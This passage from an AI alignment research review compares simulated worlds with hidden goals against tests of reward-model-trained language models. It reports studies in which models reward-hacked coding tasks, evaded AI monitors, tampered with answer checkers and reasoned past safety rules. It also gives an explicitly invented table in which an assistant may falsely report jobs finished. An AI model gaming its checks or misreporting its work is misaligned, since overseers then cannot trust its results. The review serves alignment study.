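Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closer to a reward-model test, because an AI judge supplied some of their rewards. They first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, with the judge scoring how well it did. They then gave it a conflicting reward for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems. By the end, it answered almost as many of these requests as a version that had never learned the rules. 92% of its harmful answers followed reasoning that the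 rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other version.

In a separate experiment with exploitable coding tasks, the original model's rate of cheating on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat when cheating was rewarded, and AI monitors caught fewer of their cheats.

### The two approaches compared

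| | Simulated worlds with hidden goals | Tests of systems trained on reward models or automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the true goal known? | Yes, the designer wrote it | Rarely, unless researchers use a gold reward or plant a behaviour |
| Whose goals are at stake? | Those of artificial players, or of people with assigned tasks | Those of users, labellers and developers |
| Does the system have the relevant concepts? | Only if it forms them in training | Largely, from pretraining |
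| How close is it to deployed systems? | Usually distant | Often the same type of system |
| What costs most? | Building worlds and principals, and training agents from scratch | Human judgements, large models and repairs to faulty tasks |
| Which failures can it expose? | Wrong inferences about goals, failure to adapt to a new principal, goal misgeneralisation | Overoptimisation, reward hacking, hidden behaviours, misalignment that spreads from cheating |

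Knowing the true goal makes failures easier to explain as well as to detect. Suppose an assistant flatters its users. The labellers may have preferred flattering answers, in which case the reward was wrong. Or the reward may have been right, and the assistant learned to flatter because flattery happened to accompany good answers in training. The second case would be goal misgeneralisation, which calls for more varied training instead of a better reward. With a real reward model, these two causes can be very hard to tell apart. In a simulated world, researchers can look up the reward for each training episode and see whether it ever favoured the wrong behaviour.

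The drawback of a known goal is that a designer has to be able to write it down. People can tell which of two drafts of a tactful letter to a landlord is better, even if they can't define what makes it better. This is why developers began using reward models, and it is still the main reason not to rely on simulated worlds alone.

Simulated worlds are better for testing whether an assistant distinguishes between people. A reward model that pools everyone's comparisons can hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to a question and 40% prefer long ones, and nothing in the prompt shows which a user wants. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of short answers. If the starting model gives each kind half the time and *λ* is 0.1, the best policy gives short answers 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer long answers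 then almost always get short ones, even though the reward model has correctly learned the average preference. A test with varied principals would expose this, because the assistant would do the same thing for all of them. It would also show whether the assistant looked for clues about which kind of principal it had.

Language models have the advantage of already understanding concepts such as cheating. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a sentence saying that cheating was acceptable changed how the models behaved in situations unrelated to coding. This could happen only because the models already connected cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. An agent trained from scratch in XLand has no such connections, so researchers could not have discovered this problem there. But the same concepts also help language models recognise when they are being tested, as the previous section described.

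The gap in realism is smaller than it first appears. Wang and colleagues' policies were tiny by current standards, and in *AuditBench* a Llama model plays a fictional assistant with an artificial quirk. Results like these may not hold for a leading commercial model. Still, *MiMo-V2.6* and *Avalon-M1* report reward hacking that developers found while training their own models, and no simulated world has yet produced evidence as close to real practice.

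Costs are harder to compare because they come at different stages. In a simulated world, most of the expense comes at the start, and after that adding a goal takes only a line of code. Tests on language models can begin with an existing model, and Jose and Stastny needed only 24 training steps per run. But a thorough comparison can require many tests. *AuditBench* ran 11,648 audits, 16 for each combination of 13 sets of tools and 56 models. Most such studies would be unaffordable if people had to judge every result, which is why many use AI judges, whose mistakes then affect the findings.

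Tests on the model itself are clearly more useful to a developer deciding whether to release it next month. They can show that the model cheats, hides something or behaves badly under pressure, and a good score in a simulated world would not offset any of that. Simulated worlds are better for testing whether a training method produces an assistant that serves whoever it is working for. That test requires changing the principal's goal while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do with real users.

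### Putting a language model in a world with hidden goals

Researchers could combine the two approaches by placing a language-model assistant in a generated world with a principal whose goal is hidden from it. For example, a program could generate a text description of a small warehouse and a goal, such as having the glass crates in the dry room. The principal, played by a program that imitates people, would see only part of the warehouse and could talk to the assistant. The assistant would not receive the goal, but the simulation would record at every step whether the goal was met.

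Language models know a lot about what people usually want, so an assistant might move glass to a safe place without paying attention to its principal. Some principals should therefore have unusual goals, such as leaving the glass by the loading door. The researchers could run the same warehouse with the usual goal and with the unusual one, as in the XLand test that swaps a co-player's goal, and see when the assistant's behaviour starts to differ.

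The same world could also compare ways of training. One copy of the assistant would be rewarded whenever the principal's goal was true, as in an assistance game. Another would train against a reward model fitted to the principal's comparisons between pairs of episodes, based only on what the principal had seen and heard. Some invented results show what the researchers could learn:

| Assistant | Episodes the principal approves of | Episodes in which the goal is achieved |
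|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| Trained on the goal itself | 72% | 75% |
| Trained on predicted approval | 85% | 60% |

The assistant trained on predicted approval has raised approval by 35 percentage points but success by only 10. If a fully informed principal would approve of exactly the episodes in which its goal was achieved, Wang and colleagues' index would be 1 − 10/35, or about 0.71. The recordings would show where the rest of the approval came from. The assistant might have moved only the crates its principal could see, or reported that a job was finished when it wasn't. With real users, developers would see the 85% approval rate but not the 60% success rate.

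In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle. The models could either find the answer or tamper with the program that checked it. Training rewarded them for passing the check. The researchers also calculated the exact true reward, which was for correct arithmetic, but never used it in training. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat when trained directly. Several others did so after first imitating an OpenAI model's solutions, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and one ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles.

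*Countdown-Code* has no principal, and everyone knows the goal of the puzzle. *AssistanceZero* has principals with hidden goals, but its assistant was not a language model. The work on clarifying questions pairs language-model assistants with simulated users whose intentions the assistants have to infer. Researchers could compare the two kinds of training in that setting by adding a reward model fitted to the users' approval and a hidden record of what the users wanted.

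The principals would need to be designed as carefully as the assistant. If one language model played all of them, they might share ways of hinting at what they want, and an assistant could learn those hints without getting better at understanding people. *Countdown-Code* also suggests that if the assistant starts by imitating recorded episodes, researchers should first check those recordings against the principal's true goal, because even a few in which the assistant only appeared to help could teach it to do the same.
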